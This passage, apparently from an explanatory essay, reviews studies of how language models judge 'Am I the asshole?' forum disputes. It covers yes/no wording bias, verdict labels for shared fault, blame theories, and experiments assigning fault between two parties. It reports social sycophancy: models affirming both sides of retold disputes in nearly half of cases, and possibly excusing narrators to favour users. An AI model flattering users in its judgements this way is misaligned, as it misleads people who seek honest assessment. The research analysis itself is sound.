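The wording of the question may also favour narrators. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with human participants. One experiment adapted dilemmas from the forum and asked about both an action and its opposite, in the style of "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?" According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models, which leaned towards "no".

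Answering "no" to both questions can be consistent. Someone may do nothing wrong whether they attend a cousin's wedding or skip it. But the gap was much smaller when human participants answered the same questions, so the dilemmas can't account for most of the models' bias.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found a bias towards "no" when testing for a tendency to agree. In English, changing neutral A/B options to yes/no increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, and the models favoured "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

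The forum's question is "Am I the asshole?", so a model biased towards answering "no" would sometimes fail to blame the narrator of an ESH post. It wouldn't necessarily blame the other party, though. If someone then asked, "Was my roommate the asshole?", the same bias would favour "no" again, and together the answers would amount to NAH. A bias towards "no" therefore explains leniency towards the narrator better than one-sided blame. Researchers can't distinguish the two in a two-verdict study, because they record the first "no" as NTA and never ask about the roommate.

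The models in Cheung and colleagues' study also preferred inaction to action. That could work against the narrator of an ESH post, who may have retaliated when they could have done nothing.

The bias seems to come from training after pretraining. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 favoured "no", but the pretrained version and a version trained on data from psychology experiments didn't. The comparison doesn't separate instruction tuning from preference training, so it doesn't show which of them caused the bias.

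Newer models don't all lean the same way. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. Huang paired questions such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" and calculated

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

where *p*₊ is the probability that the model supports a course of action when "yes" expresses support, and *p*₋ is the probability that it does so when "no" expresses support. A model that always answers "no" has *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1, so *b* is −1. A model whose answers don't depend on the wording has *b* = 0.

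Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning turned off. Huang also reversed the order of the options, and so traced −0.70 of this score to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position among the options. GPT-5.6 Luna's score was close to zero (−0.08), but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced everything else.

If these tendencies carry over to quarrels, Sonnet 4.5 would tend to answer no when a narrator asks "Am I the asshole?", and Luna would tend to answer yes. This is a guess, because Huang's dilemmas included no quarrels with a shared-fault option. If it is right, asking every model the same yes-or-no question could make some look lenient and others harsh for reasons unrelated to the narrator.

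### One label for a mixed judgement

Suppose a model and the commenters both put 80% of the fault on the roommate and 20% on the narrator. If the model answers ESH only when each person has at least 30% of the fault, it will answer NTA. If the commenters require only 15%, they will answer ESH, even though they divide the fault the same way as the model.

If this explanation is right, the model's written reasoning should mention the narrator's fault even when the label doesn't. GPT-5 mini's "You're both at fault" under a YTA label in the gender study shows a similar mismatch, but that prompt allowed only two verdicts. With five, a model can answer ESH, so the format does much less to push it toward blaming one party. Oh and Demberg concluded that biases in how researchers present the options had distorted earlier findings about models' moral judgements. That is a reason to distrust small differences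 between label sets, but it doesn't show that labels make models one-sided.

Huang's free-text test suggests that the labels aren't the only cause. The models described what they would do in their own words, and two other models classified the answers. Both classifiers found a clear commitment to one course of action in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, so removing the options did not make the models noncommittal. But the prompt asked for a decision between two mutually exclusive courses of action, whereas two roommates can both be at fault. When models reply freely to actual forum posts, they blame the narrator alone much less often, but the evidence on whether they blame both people more often is poor.

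### One wrongdoer and one victim

The theory of dyadic morality holds that people understand a moral wrong as one person, the agent, harming another, the patient, and that they blame the agent. In related work, the psychologists Gray and Wegner found that people who appear as victims can escape blame.

Many shared-fault quarrels don't fit this pattern of one wrongdoer and one victim. In "my roommate ate my food for months", the roommate is the agent and the narrator is the patient. In "I threw out everything on his shelf", they swap roles. A reader who wants a single wrongdoer has to play down one of the two sentences. The errors could therefore favor either party, which fits the observation that some models answer YTA when the narrator has retaliated.

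In *The Blame Game*, Xi and Singh (2023) looked for this pattern in 32,696 forum posts from July 2020 to July 2021. They used software to identify who did what to whom in each sentence, then calculated how often the narrator and the other people appeared as agents or patients. They used these measures, along with many others, to predict whether the official verdict was YTA or NTA.

| Role in the story | Odds ratio for blaming the narrator |
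|---|---|
| Narrator as agent | 1.93 |
| Narrator as patient | 0.53 |
| Other party as agent | 0.93 |
| Other party as patient | 1.01 |

About 38% of the posts had a YTA verdict. Starting from that figure, a one-unit rise in the narrator's agent score would raise the chance of YTA to about 54%, and a one-unit rise in the patient score would lower it to about 24%.

The results for the narrator fit the theory well, but those for the other party don't. If readers looked for a wrongdoer and a victim as a pair, they should blame the narrator more when the other party suffers, yet the odds ratio is almost exactly 1. The results for emotion words are also inconsistent. Describing the narrator with words for sadness lowered the odds of YTA to about a third, as one would expect for a victim, but words for fear more than doubled the odds. Readers may blame narrators who describe themselves as doing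 things, without casting anyone as the victim.

Xi and Singh also found that men were more likely than women to be blamed, whether they were the narrator or the other party. They connect this with a stereotype of women as the ones who suffer harm. The same stereotype could help explain why models blame a narrator more when the other party is a woman.

Xi and Singh discarded every ESH post, so their data contain only quarrels in which forum users blamed exactly one side. The data therefore can't show whether casting someone as a victim ever leads people to blame only one side when both are at fault. Xi and Singh also studied human votes, so any conclusion about models is an inference.

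### Do models judge each person separately?

Other psychological theories of blame leave more room for shared fault. Attribution theory asks about each person's state of mind and circumstances, and one person's answers don't limit the other's. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, built a test around five questions from this tradition:

- Did the person intend the action?
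- Did they act freely?
- Did they know, or should they have known, what would happen?
- Could they have prevented it?
- Did they have a duty to prevent it?

The answer to all five questions could be yes for both the roommate and the narrator. Both acted deliberately and freely, and each could have foreseen the harm and avoided it. A model that applied the questions properly to each of them should have little difficulty reaching ESH.

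Yu and colleagues asked 32 models 7,639 questions about how much responsibility or blame a person deserved, with the options "no", "low", "medium" and "high". Some questions described invented scenarios, such as a military exercise in which a general, a platoon leader and a soldier each contribute to an accident. Others were based on forum posts that the researchers had shortened and rewritten with fictional names. The models agreed only partly with two psychology experts, and larger models tended to agree more.

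The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each of the five factors from the internal activity of some of the models. They then shifted that activity in the direction the probe had found. Some factors were readable, and shifting them changed the judgement in the way the theory predicts, which for intention means that a stronger signal should increase blame. So models appear to use at least some of the factors that a shared-fault verdict needs.

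This doesn't show that they combine the ingredients correctly for two people. The questions based on forum posts were about only one person in each story, so a model could rate the narrator's blame as high without being tested on the roommate's. Yu and colleagues also kept only questions on which both experts agreed. This probably removed some of the quarrels where blame is hardest to divide.

### Disputes in which nobody is the narrator

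Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, asked six models to assign fault between two people. In one dispute, both had the same eye injury and each blamed the other. Every model treated them equally in all 200 runs. This supports the slanted-story explanation, since two matching accounts give a model no basis for favoring one person. However, Lee's "equivalent" category includes both equal blame and refusals to say who was more responsible, so it could contain verdicts resembling ESH, NAH or INFO.

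Lee then made one person a surgeon and the other a painter. GPT-5.6 Terra and Llama 3.3 still treated them equally every time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 197 runs. The other three often blamed the painter: Gemini 3.5 Flash in 146 runs, Qwen3 in 171 and Grok 4.5 in 193. Across all the models, 512 of the 523 unequal verdicts went against the painter. Lee thinks the jobs suggest a story in which the painter swings a brush carelessly while the surgeon has steady hands. A small clue about who probably caused the harm was enough to turn equal blame into one-sided blame.

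The models gave one-sided verdicts on a quarrel between a dog owner and a cat owner, even without job titles. Claude and Grok always blamed the dog owner, and GPT did so in 177 of 200 runs. Nobody voted on this dispute, so there is no human verdict to compare with these answers, and they may be right. But forum verdicts and loyalty to a narrator are unlikely causes of the one-sidedness, because the case was not a forum post and neither owner was telling the story alone.

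These results fit the idea that models look for the most likely wrongdoer. Another of Lee's disputes shows that they don't always look for a single victim. A student and a professor each claimed that the other had struck first, and Lee recorded which of them the models advised on protection. Grok advised both people in nearly every run. When the student had a medical report, GPT advised only the student in 130 runs, but when the professor had the report, it advised both in 196 of 199 valid runs. A model that can treat two people as victims should also be able to treat both as wrongdoers, although Lee's test didn't require this.

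### Which explanations can the evidence tell apart?

The closest thing to a test of the last column in the table of predictions uses pairs of posts. Researchers take a post that the forum judged NTA, retell it from the other party's side, and ask a model to judge each version YTA or NTA. *ELEPHANT* includes 1,591 such pairs. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's summary of the result, models affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that favouring both opponents requires inconsistent moral judgements.

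In those cases, the models didn't consistently blame the same person. This counts against fixed casting as a complete explanation, but base rates, approval and a slanted story would each lead to NTA both times. The single-label explanation also predicts two NTA verdicts when a model would have answered NAH (nobody at fault) but can only choose between YTA and NTA. The two verdicts may therefore be consistent.

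Third-person retellings don't separate the remaining explanations either. They can remove the user's stake in the answer, the signs of the forum and some of the narrator's slant at once, so a change in the verdict could come from any of these. Lee's disputes isolate causes better, and they make it likely that models can become one-sided without a user to please, but they are short invented cases with no community verdict.

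The causes could also work together on the same ESH post. The narrator's version might make the roommate look like the main wrongdoer, and a tendency to favour users might then lead the model to excuse what the narrator did to the shelf. Existing tests couldn't distinguish this combination from either cause acting alone.
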